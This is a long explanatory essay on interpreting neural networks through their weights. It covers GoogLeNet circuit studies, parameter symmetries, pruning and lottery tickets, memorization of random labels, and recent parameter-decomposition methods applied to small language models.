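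In tests with artificial patterns, group f responded to fine texture and group c to coarse texture, largely regardless of angle. Grids a and b were almost exact opposites, so wherever fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it. The second explanation was therefore right. Even an earlier unit that responded to texture changes at a particular angle seemed to contribute mainly as a detector of fine texture.

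Units in the next layer that respond to object boundaries rely heavily on these detectors. Of the 20 units that receive the largest weights from the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Most boundary units respond regardless of which side has the finer texture.

### Weights several layers apart

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the general methods behind these results. It compares weights to the instructions of a compiled program, which are hard to follow until someone has named the variables. Optimized pictures serve as the names. The researchers put a picture beside each end of a grid of weights and started with the largest weights. For a car detector in a later layer, they also made a picture for each position in the grid, combining all the inputs there. These pictures showed windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

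Often the units that researchers want to relate are not in neighbouring layers. In that case they multiply the weights along each path from one unit to the other and add up the products:

E(k, i) = Σ V(k, j)·W(j, i), summed over all middle units j

Here W(j, i) is the weight from early unit i to middle unit j, and V(k, j) is the weight from j to late unit k. The results are called expanded weights. For example, the largest weights into one mixed3b unit come from five units that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights from the layer before those five show that together they make the mixed3b unit respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

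Expanded weights also let researchers skip bottlenecks, which are layers with few channels whose units often mix many features. Researchers skipped a bottleneck when calculating the grids for GoogLeNet's curve detectors, so their account of even the best-understood circuit depends on a calculation that ignores one cut-off at zero.

Ignoring the cut-off can hide a connection completely, for the same reason that adding the pictures of two opposite edge filters gave a blank picture. A boundary unit takes input from texture detectors that are mirror images of each other, so its expanded weights on fine texture cancel, even though fine texture on just one side excites it. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in GoogLeNet. They suggest calculating the slopes for a particular image, which takes the cut-offs into account but describes the network only near that image. The other options they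 list are finding the largest slope any image can produce and sorting the slopes from many images into a few typical cases.

### Dog heads

One circuit that Olah and colleagues traced in later layers spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. Over three of the layers, one set of units responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other. Units in the last layer combine input from both sets to respond to a head facing either way. The positions of the weights also make sense, since a unit for a head with a neck has positive weights on the head detector only on the side where the head should be.

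Olah reports that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused GoogLeNet to misclassify animals facing right. Researchers can predict this kind of effect from a circuit, but not from a list of the photographs that most activate the unit.

The dog-head circuit also bears on the dispute about texture. A network could detect dogs from fur, eyes and snouts in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had found something more elaborate. Still, they note that more direct paths to the head detectors bypass the left and right units. The circuit doesn't contradict Geirhos and colleagues' results, because a network can have units that respond to the arrangement of parts and still base most of its answers on texture.

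### How much of the network did they explain?

In slides from 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 units, so these figures imply that the group understood only about a quarter of the rest. The group examined the weights in detail for far fewer units than it counted as understood. Olah also wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network" and proposed fully understanding a single one as a challenge.

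The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. In their experience, the basic function of a family of units is usually clear at a glance, but checking it carefully takes a long time. Their first impressions may usually be right, but without the checking it's hard to know how often they are wrong. The researchers gave many units in the first five layers only a few minutes of attention each, and they regard some of their categories as convenient labels rather than real families.

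The group's examples were favourable in some ways. It started with the early layers because they are close to the pixels and have relatively few units, and it published detailed studies of the families it understood best. To let readers check for cherry-picking, it also published diagrams of the first five layers where anyone can click on a unit to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction. By the fifth layer, many units had no simple description. Some seemed to be partway towards detecting parts of animals but also responded to many other things.

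Even for a well-understood unit, researchers look at only some of the weights. Each curve detector has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 expanded weights on the layer below, and a hundred weights of 0.01 can matter as much as a single weight of 1. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the small weights.

Polysemantic units make small weights a particular concern. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues found that one layer of GoogLeNet has a unit dedicated to cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart, and Olah and colleagues attribute it to superposition instead.

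In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) calls superposition a fundamental challenge, because until researchers understand it, a network may suddenly behave in ways nobody expected. Olah also objects that people often treat interpretability as either easy or impossible. Olah suspects that fully explaining a network is harder than reconstructing a very large program such as the Linux kernel without its source code, but thinks it may still be possible. The curve detectors support that possibility for a small part of one network, but provide little evidence about whether the method could cover the other 10,000 units in a reasonable time.

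Sparse autoencoders offer a way to trace circuits between features that don't match single units. If m and n are the directions of two features in neighbouring layers, and W is the table of weights between the layers, the weight between the features is

m W nᵀ

which adds up all the unit-to-unit weights, each multiplied by the two units' shares in their features. Researchers can also remove a feature and see which features in the next layer change most. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* gives an example from GoogLeNet in which features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces. That feature in turn feeds others for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. The pattern is similar to the dog-head circuit, and it comes from layers where polysemantic units had held back the original project. But the paper offers only a few examples, and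 it concludes that an overview of the whole network would need automated methods.

### Do the same circuits form elsewhere?

Months of work on ten units would be easier to justify if the results also applied to other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, a 19-layer VGG and a 50-layer ResNet, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". They also warned that two units can be active on nearly the same photographs without detecting the same thing. For example, one might detect fur texture and the other dogs' bodies.

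*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that these detectors appear at a similar depth in four networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In AlexNet and in versions of Inception V3 and ResNet, the weights combine a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group with opposite signs, as they do in GoogLeNet. The pattern appears even in networks without GoogLeNet's bottleneck, which might otherwise have explained why the weights are so simple. These matching weights are good evidence that one small circuit forms repeatedly in networks trained on photographs.

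In 2020 some neuroscientists suggested to the group that brains might contain high-low frequency detectors too. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature in artificial networks first and then in animals would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something similar in mice, described in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded from thousands of neurons and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used this network to make 20 images that differed as much as possible but that it predicted would all excite the neuron strongly. For many neurons, one part of the image always contained the same coarse pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a particular finer texture.

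The images came from an artificial network, so the pattern might have come from that network rather than the mouse. To check, the researchers showed the images to the same neurons the next day. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, close to the 85% that the network had predicted. The mouse neurons therefore do respond this way, but they require a specific pattern on the coarse side, while GoogLeNet's detectors combine a general group of coarse-texture units. Ding and colleagues also found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed them. GoogLeNet's boundary units are likewise less selective than the texture detectors that feed them, but this loose similarity doesn't show that mice and GoogLeNet share a circuit.

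Nearly all of this evidence concerns simple visual features, which may recur because photographs everywhere contain curves and blurred backgrounds. Other tasks give less reason for confidence. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match units between NETtalk networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Olah notes that some networks trained to play Atari games seem to learn few meaningful features. Olah and colleagues write that if circuits mostly differ between networks, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

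## What was known about weights in general and outside vision

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from networks that classify photographs, which were unusually easy to study. People can see at a glance what a set of photographs has in common, and a program can display first-layer filters as pictures. Hubel and Wiesel's findings in cats had given researchers an idea of what to look for. Researchers had much less of this help with networks for text, speech or games. They learned some facts about weights that hold for many kinds of network, but few of those facts explain what a particular weight does.

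### Networks that read text

The best-known early results outside vision are those that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel. These networks were recurrent, meaning that they read one character at a time, use the same weights at every step, and feed the outputs of their units back in as inputs to the next step. One of the most successful kinds was the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which every unit has a memory cell. If c is the value in the cell, each new character changes it to

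f·c + i·g

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1, and g is a new value between −1 and 1. Each comes from its own weighted sum of the current input and the previous outputs.

A cell could use this rule to remember whether the text is inside a quotation. On most characters f is 1 and i is 0, so c stays the same. An opening quotation mark makes f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, which sets c to 1. A closing mark makes f and i both 0, which resets c to 0. A person could choose weights by hand that do this, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that training on real text produces such a cell.

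"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" (2015) coloured each character of a text by a cell's activation to look for patterns. One cell was active inside quotations. Another started high at the beginning of each line and declined with every character, which would help to predict the line break. Others switched on inside comments or rose as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell kept track of passages of about 230 characters, although the network was trained on only 100 characters at a time. The networks also predicted some special characters better than a statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters, so they evidently used a longer memory.

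Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of the cells had a role people could understand. Even for those, the evidence came from how the cells responded. In the first layer of a 512-cell network that reads *War and Peace*, each gate has 87 weights on known text characters and 512 on the previous outputs of cells, most of which have no known role. Karpathy and colleagues did not trace the quotation cell's weights to check whether it works like the cell described above. They came closest to describing a mechanism when they measured the gates and found that f was nearly always above 0.9 in some cells, so those cells kept their values for a very long time.

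*LSTMVis* (2016) introduced a tool for exploring such cells and tested it on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep. This task requires a network to keep track of the nesting depth, and several units appeared to do so. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found one unit out of 4,096 that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. By fixing its value, they could make the network write either kind of review. This is better evidence than coloured text because it shows that the unit affects the output. Transformers, a newer architecture, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models, so later researchers had to start again with different components.

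### One function, many sets of weights

Very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all the weights into and out of them, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. There are 100!, or about 10^158, ways to order 100 units. *Hyper-Representations* (2021) shows that with several layers, the numbers of orderings multiply. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces the observation about swapping units to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and collects many other changes that don't affect the output.

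Flipping signs is one way to change a network's weights without changing its output. For units that use tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, reversing the sign of a unit's total input reverses the sign of its output. Reversing the signs of a unit's bias and of all the weights into and out of it therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, calculate that a layer of 10 such units has 3.7 billion equivalent versions, counting both sign flips and reorderings of the units. Sign flips also work for the S-shaped units in Nielsen's digit network if one adjusts the next layer's biases, so its 30 middle units have about 3 × 10^41 versions. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that a tiny fraction of the space of possible weights contains at least one version of every function the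 network can compute.

Reed and Marks also describe a result by Sussmann about networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. If none of the units is removable, the network's function determines its weights, except that units can be reordered and signs flipped.

The weights and biases of a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing its output. Suppose a unit has one input with a weight of 2, a bias of 1, and an output weight of 3. Doubling the input weight and bias and halving the output weight gives 4, 2 and 1.5. On an input of 1, the original unit contributes 3 × max(0, 2 + 1) = 9 and the rescaled one contributes 1.5 × max(0, 4 + 2) = 9. They agree on every other input too. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so infinitely many sets of weights and biases give the same output.

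The size of a single weight therefore means little by itself. In this example, the 4 is no more important than the 2. In all the versions, the product of the weights along the path is 6 and the unit switches on at an input of −0.5. The expanded weights that researchers calculated for GoogLeNet are sums of such products, so reordering or rescaling the middle units doesn't change them.

Newer components make single weights even less informative. Batch normalization rescales each unit's total to a standard range, so doubling all the weights into a unit has no effect, even without a compensating change elsewhere. In a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, two of the weight matrices matter only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse can change every number in both without changing the output.

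In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to challenge a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data, which was that good networks lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. If all the first-layer weights of a small ReLU network are multiplied by 10 and the second-layer weights are divided by 10, the curvature of the loss falls by a factor of 100 along the first-layer weights and rises by a factor of 100 along the second-layer weights. The network is now much sharper in some directions, but it computes the same function and does equally well on new data.

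This shows that most of the usual definitions of flatness measure something other than the function the network computes. The same objection applies to any statistic that differs between equivalent versions of a network. Flatness could still be linked to performance among the networks that gradient descent finds, since training has no reason to produce such lopsided layers.

Weight decay removes part of the ambiguity. In the example above, the squares of 2 and 3 add up to 13, and those of 4 and 1.5 add up to 18.25. Leaving the bias aside, the smallest possible total is 12, when both weights are √6, or about 2.45. Training with weight decay should push the unit towards these equal weights.

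The ambiguity also affects activations. One can add units whose effects on the output cancel, or duplicate a unit and split its output weight between the copies. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, used such changes to build networks that compute exactly the same function but represent the similarities between inputs in almost unrelated ways, which is a problem for anyone who infers a network's computation from its activations. They also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights makes the representation unique and gives each feature a strength that matches its contribution to the output. Their proofs cover networks with one hidden layer.

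Researchers can now undo some of the reordering. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Git Re-Basin, a 2023 method that reorders one network's units to match another's and then merges the two networks. Separately trained networks can therefore be more alike than they appear when their raw weights are compared directly.

### How many of the weights matter

Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, started from the observation that first-layer filters for images are smooth, so a weight is usually close to the average of its neighbours. They let training set the weights at a few randomly chosen positions in each filter and filled in the rest with a formula:

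w = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹ w_α

Here w_α is the list of learned weights, K contains the closeness of their positions to each other, k contains the closeness of those positions to every position in the filter, and λ is a constant that smooths the result. Each missing weight is a combination of the learned ones, with nearby positions usually counting most. For example, if 500 units each learned weights for 39 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, training would set 19,500 weights and the formula would supply the other 372,500, or 95% of the total. For deeper layers whose inputs have no natural positions, Denil and colleagues replaced closeness with how strongly the input units' activations vary together.

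In the best case, more than 95% of a network's weights could be predicted without any loss of accuracy. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, learning only 25% of the weights and predicting the rest made almost no difference to accuracy.

The number of weights in a network can therefore be a large overestimate of how much it has learned. But the formula can complete an edge filter without anyone knowing that it is an edge filter, so the result does not help explain what the weights do. The method relies on writing a large weight table as the product of two narrow ones, an idea that is still used. LoRA, a common technique for adapting language models since 2021, trains only such a product and adds it to the original weights.

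Pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network, is another test of redundancy. The obvious rule is to delete the smallest weights first, but rescaling can make an important weight as small as one likes. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, instead estimated how much each deletion would raise the cost. At the end of training the cost has almost no slope, so the effect depends mainly on its curvature. Deleting a weight u with curvature h raises the cost by about

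s = h·u²/2

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a score of 0.02, while a weight of 0.2 with a curvature of 4 has a score of 0.08, so the smaller weight is four times as important. Rescaling changes the size of a weight but not this score, because doubling a weight divides its curvature by four.

Le Cun and colleagues applied the method to a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters. After they deleted about 1,500 of them and retrained the rest, the network performed almost as well as before. When they charted the scores for an older network with 10,000 parameters, they were surprised to find that they could remove an entire layer. This halved the number of parameters, and the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits.

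The score predicted the rise in loss well only for about the first 800 deletions, partly because it treats each weight separately. If two identical units have output weights of 5 and −5, deleting either weight alone changes the network's output, but deleting both does not, because their contributions cancel. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) took such interactions into account and reported that the earlier methods "often remove the wrong weights".

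If a small network is enough in the end, why not train a small one from the start? Researchers had found that pruned networks were hard to train again from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way around this:

1. Start with random weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their original starting values, and repeat from step 2.

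After seven rounds of pruning, about 21% of the weights are left. Pruned to this size, a digit-recognition network that began with 266,000 weights reached its best result on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network and was slightly more accurate. With 3.6% of its weights, it still matched the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving connections new random values, the pruned networks learned more slowly than the full network and lost accuracy after much less pruning.

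Frankle and Carbin call the pruned networks that train well "winning tickets", because their lucky starting values make them easy to train. They also conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent trains a full network by finding and training such a subset of its weights. Their experiments show that a network's random starting weights can affect what it learns. But they chose which weights to keep by size, and knowing which weights were kept does not explain what those weights compute together.

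The method was also harder to apply to larger networks. Frankle and Carbin's deeper networks needed a low learning rate or one that rose gradually. Later researchers working on ImageNet had to reset the weights to values from shortly after the start of training. Finding a ticket also takes a lot of compute, because it means training the network repeatedly. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems.

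### Networks that stay mostly random

Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, trained only some of the filters in each layer and left the rest at their random starting values. For comparison, they also trained networks in which those other filters were zero. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of network, a wide residual network and a DenseNet:

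| Network | Filters trained | Others random | Others zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 10% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Wide residual network | 40% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| DenseNet | 10% | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet | 40% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

The fully trained wide residual network reached 96.2%, only about two percentage points more than when 90% of its filters were left random. Harder tasks required training more of the filters. On a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a network with 10% of its filters trained reached 21.8%, compared with 35.5% for a fully trained one.

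Rosenfeld and Tsotsos argue that attempts to interpret what networks represent may be less meaningful than people think, because random features can be nearly as powerful as learned ones. I don't think the table supports this very well. With 40% of the filters trained, replacing the random ones with zeros lowered accuracy by less than one point, so those networks seem to have needed little besides their trained filters, which might be as easy to interpret as any others. The argument is stronger for the DenseNet with 10% of its filters trained, where the random filters added 6.6 points of accuracy.

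### The same network can memorize

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set with a random one. A photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck", so a network could only memorize the answers. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, still learned the random label of every training image. On new images it scored 9.8%, about what guessing would give.

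When trained on the true labels, the same network also got every training image right, but it scored between 86% and 89% on new images, depending on whether the researchers used weight decay and random cropping. The researchers did not have to change the learning settings for the random labels, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

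Architecture, size and training accuracy therefore can't show whether a network has learned something general or just memorized answers. The difference is in the parameter values. The result also undermined several established theories that attributed good performance on new data to limits on what a type of network could fit.

In 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the ability to memorize random labels does not mean that networks memorize when there are real patterns to learn. In ablation experiments, Morcos and colleagues also found a difference between networks that memorize and networks that generalize. Neither finding shows where in the weights a network stores the label of a particular image.

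### What biases can do on their own

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n different inputs of d numbers each. Their construction shows how much can depend on biases. All the hidden units have the same d input weights, which turn each input into a single number z. Suppose that three inputs have z = 1, 2 and 3, and that three units have biases of 0, −1 and −2. With output weights of 1, −2 and 2, the network gives the first and third inputs the label 1 and the second the label 0:

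| z | max(0, z) | max(0, z − 1) | max(0, z − 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each unit switches on one input later than the one before, so its output weight can correct the answer for that input without changing the earlier answers. The same method works for any labels and any number of inputs. The three units cannot be told apart by their input weights alone.

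In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so making an image brighter by multiplying every pixel value by the same number can't change which class gets the highest score.

Biases are usually a very small share of a network's parameters, but training little else can raise accuracy well above chance. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos trained only the scale and bias that batch normalization applies to each channel, and left all the other parameters random. They trained about 24,000 of a DenseNet's 800,000 parameters, and it reached 60.9% accuracy after ten passes through CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. A wide residual network, with 7,200 of its 5.9 million parameters trained, reached only 30.2%.

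Other researchers have trained biases without the scales. In 2021 Elad Ben Zaken and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, to new tasks by changing only its biases, which make up less than 0.1% of its parameters. On small and medium-sized training sets, the results were competitive with retraining the whole model. In 2024 Ezekiel Williams and colleagues proved that training only the biases of a sufficiently wide network with random weights can make it approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. One reason this is plausible is that a very negative bias switches a ReLU off for every input in the range, so training can pick useful units from a large random supply, much as pruning does.

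In a network like this, training leaves the random weights unchanged, so someone who inspected only the weights would find no trace of what the network had learned.

### Statistics without meaning

Some researchers looked for statistics of the weights that predict how good a network is, without trying to work out what any weight does. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the best-known tool for this, WeightWatcher. For each layer's weight table W, it calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. For a table of random numbers, these eigenvalues have a fairly sharp upper limit. In well-trained networks, some are much larger, and the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ is roughly proportional to λ^−α. Better networks generally have a smaller α. In 2021, Martin, Mahoney and Tongsu Peng tested such measures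 on hundreds of published networks for images and text, and found that they could help distinguish well-trained networks from poorly trained ones without any data.

In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues trained many thousands of small image networks, summarized each layer's weights and biases with simple statistics such as the mean and variance, and trained a program to predict each network's accuracy from these summaries. The program ranked the networks very accurately.

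These statistics can't show what a network computes. Randomly shuffling the columns of every weight table would leave all the eigenvalues and each layer's mean and variance unchanged, but the network would almost certainly stop working. The predictions succeed because ordinarily trained networks differ from one another in regular ways. A network that had thoroughly learned the wrong task might well score as well as one that had learned the right task.

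Han and colleagues describe how this work has grown into a field in which researchers train networks on the weights of other networks. Many of the newer methods give the same result for two versions of a network that differ only in the order of their neurons. These methods can predict properties such as accuracy and help people search large collections of models, but Han and colleagues still list scaling them to large models as an open question.

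## Splitting weight matrices into parts and asking language models to read them

Statistics such as eigenvalues don't show what a weight matrix computes, and sparse autoencoders don't use the matrix at all. An autoencoder may find a direction for wheels in one layer and a direction for cars in the next without showing which weights turn one into the other. Transcoders, small extra networks trained to imitate how a layer turns its inputs into outputs, come closer to showing this. But a transcoder has its own weights, which, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, makes it hard to know which of the original parameters to edit.

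Since 2025, some researchers have returned to studying the weights. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simpler parts and identifies which parts the network needs for which inputs. In weight-space programming, researchers give the weights to a large language model and ask it what they do. A good test of either method is whether its account predicts what the network does on new inputs, since an account that fits only the inputs used to make it is little better than a record of them.

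### How to split a matrix

Take a layer with two inputs and two units, and ignore the biases. None of its four weights is zero, but the table of weights is the sum of two simpler tables:

```
3  1     2  2      1 -1
1  3  =  2  2  +  -1  1
```

On the input (1, 1), the table of 2s gives (4, 4) and the other table gives (0, 0), so removing the other table changes nothing. On the input (1, −1), the table of 2s gives (0, 0) and the other table gives (2, −2). Each table's output depends on only one property of the input (the sum of the two numbers, or their difference) and always lies along a single direction. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix.

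Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix W in this form:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Here V is the direction a part reads, U is the direction it writes, and Δ is the remainder. On an input x, each part contributes (V·x)U. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which split to use. The same matrix is also the sum of two other rank-one matrices, one containing its left column and the other its right column. If the network only receives inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), each input uses one part of the sum-and-difference split but both parts of the column split. For inputs like (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reverse is true. The right decomposition therefore depends on the data, so it is worth checking on other data.

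Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- the parts add up to the original weights;
- the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input;
- removing the parts it doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged;
- each part does as little as possible.

The requirement that unneeded parts be removable "in any combination" is strict. A pruner can safely delete the two identical units described earlier, with output weights of 5 and −5, together but not separately, so this rule counts both as needed. A looser rule could count both as unneeded.

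The strict rule also stops the method from creating overly narrow parts. Suppose the method replaced a part that detects dogs with a hundred parts, one for each dog photograph in the training set, and marked only one as needed at a time, which would look economical. The rule allows the other ninety-nine to stay switched on, so their contributions would spoil the output.

### From slopes to an adversary

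Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered for a given input. Each part was a full set of parameters for the network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory, and the method was limited to toy models.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, uses rank-one parts of single matrices instead. It also replaces the slopes with direct tests. A second network learns to predict how much the original network needs each part for a given input, as a number g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A part stays as it is when g = 1 and can shrink by any amount or disappear when g = 0.

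Random tests can miss harmful combinations. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded parts each shift a score by 0.01, half up and half down. Multiplying them by random numbers between 0 and 1 typically changes the total by only about 0.1, because the effects mostly cancel. Removing just the 500 parts that push the score up lowers it by 5.

The version from April 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition, uses gradient ascent on the error to search for such combinations and trains the parts to keep the error low under them. It also penalises parts that are needed for many inputs. Without this penalty, a single part could cover several unrelated computations that never occur together.

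### Ten thousand parts of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained to predict text. They split 24 weight matrices, leaving out only the large tables that convert tokens to activations and activations back to predictions. The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used only 9,972, and an average token required 205 of them. When they varied the maximum by a factor of eight, the number of parts used hardly changed, whereas larger transcoders kept finding more features. This suggests that the number of parts used reflects something about the network.

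The parts reproduce the network's predictions on held-out text only approximately. The original network has a loss of 2.71, where lower is better, and all the parts together, without the remainder Δ, reach 2.72. Using only the parts with some predicted importance for each token (205 parts per token) raises the loss to 2.94. The original network had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so an explanation that uses only those parts misses much of what the network learned later.

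The third requirement holds only against a weak adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the network's predicted probabilities moved. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were unrelated to the original ones. The team argues that complete robustness would not be desirable, but removing some combinations of the parts that the method marks as unneeded clearly does change the predictions.

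The method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active elements than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives. Separate runs of the method also produce different parts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the best-matching parts from two runs averaged only about 0.5.

#### A circuit for recent tokens

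Still, some of the parts lead to explanations that researchers can test. In an attention layer, query weights act on the current token and key weights act on the tokens it might draw on. The layer has six heads, each with its own query and key weights. Once both matrices are split into parts, the attention score between a current token x and an earlier token x′ becomes a sum over pairs of parts, and each pair contributes

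(V_q·x) (U_q·R U_k) (V_k·x′)

where q is a query part, k is a key part, and R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The middle factor contains no activations. Researchers can calculate it from the parameters for every pair and every distance before running the network on any text, although they need average activations to know whether a pair usually raises or lowers attention.

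One pair in the second layer had a middle factor that was large for the nearest tokens and small or negative for distant ones, so the pair should make the network attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing query parts one at a time. Only removing this pair's query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head that had a moderate or large amount of it.

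The pair produces this behaviour across several heads, although researchers usually credit it to a single "previous-token head" and this network has one that fits the description. Studying each head separately would therefore have revealed only part of the mechanism. Another pair in the same layer detects phrases such as "it is". Its key part responds to "it" and its query part to forms of "to be" and similar verbs.

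As a proof of concept, the team also manually edited the parameters involved in the network's predictions about emotions. If an edit has the effect the explanation implies, the explanation has predicted something new, but a single edit can't show how often this works.

### Decomposing one task at a time

Splitting a whole network takes a lot of computation, even for one this small. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that takes less computation because it splits only the weights that matter for chosen inputs.

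Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone would not work. In the two-by-two example, suppose (1, 1) is the only input of interest. A part that reads just the first number and writes (4, 4) would reproduce the output perfectly. But it would also respond to (1, −1), which it should not, so removing it would change the outputs for other inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of text. The parts must reproduce the output without the remainder Δ on the chosen inputs. On ordinary text, Δ stays on and the training favours parts that are rarely needed there.

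After checking the method on toy models and on two short prompts, they applied it to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, using the same four-layer network. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts. They then ran the network on these parts alone, with code from a collection that had not been used to find them. The parts carried over to the new CSS, where the network's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language the divergence was 2 or more, and on English text the network mostly predicted "the".

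A stricter test used a 12-layer network with 85 million parameters, not counting its token tables. Programmers nearly always import the software libraries numpy and pandas by writing "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the network had memorised both endings. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of parts that seemed to store these endings, and swapped the directions that the parts in each pair write. If they had identified the parts correctly, the network should now complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". It did, including in the middle of real code, and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They tried the swap on only those two pairs, so they didn't pick this result from many attempts.

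This is among the best evidence for parameter decomposition, because the method was not optimised for swaps. But the paper acknowledges that short memorised endings are easy targets. Networks also sometimes perform one task with several redundant mechanisms, and a decomposition may find only one of them.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended the method to larger networks by tying each part of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations. One number determines both whether the feature is present and whether the part is switched on. Training then compares the parts' output with that of the one matrix, instead of tracing their effects through all the later layers.

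The experiments split one matrix in each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. To score the parts, a language model was shown five pieces of text, four that activate one part and one that activates a different part, and was asked to find the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time for the matrix from Gemma-2-2B. With parts from the adversarial method, it succeeded 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

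However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and withstand removal in any combination, because enforcing them had mixed or negative effects. Their parts are much easier to label, but there is less reason to think that the network computes with exactly those parts. They also split only one matrix, which is far less than a whole model.

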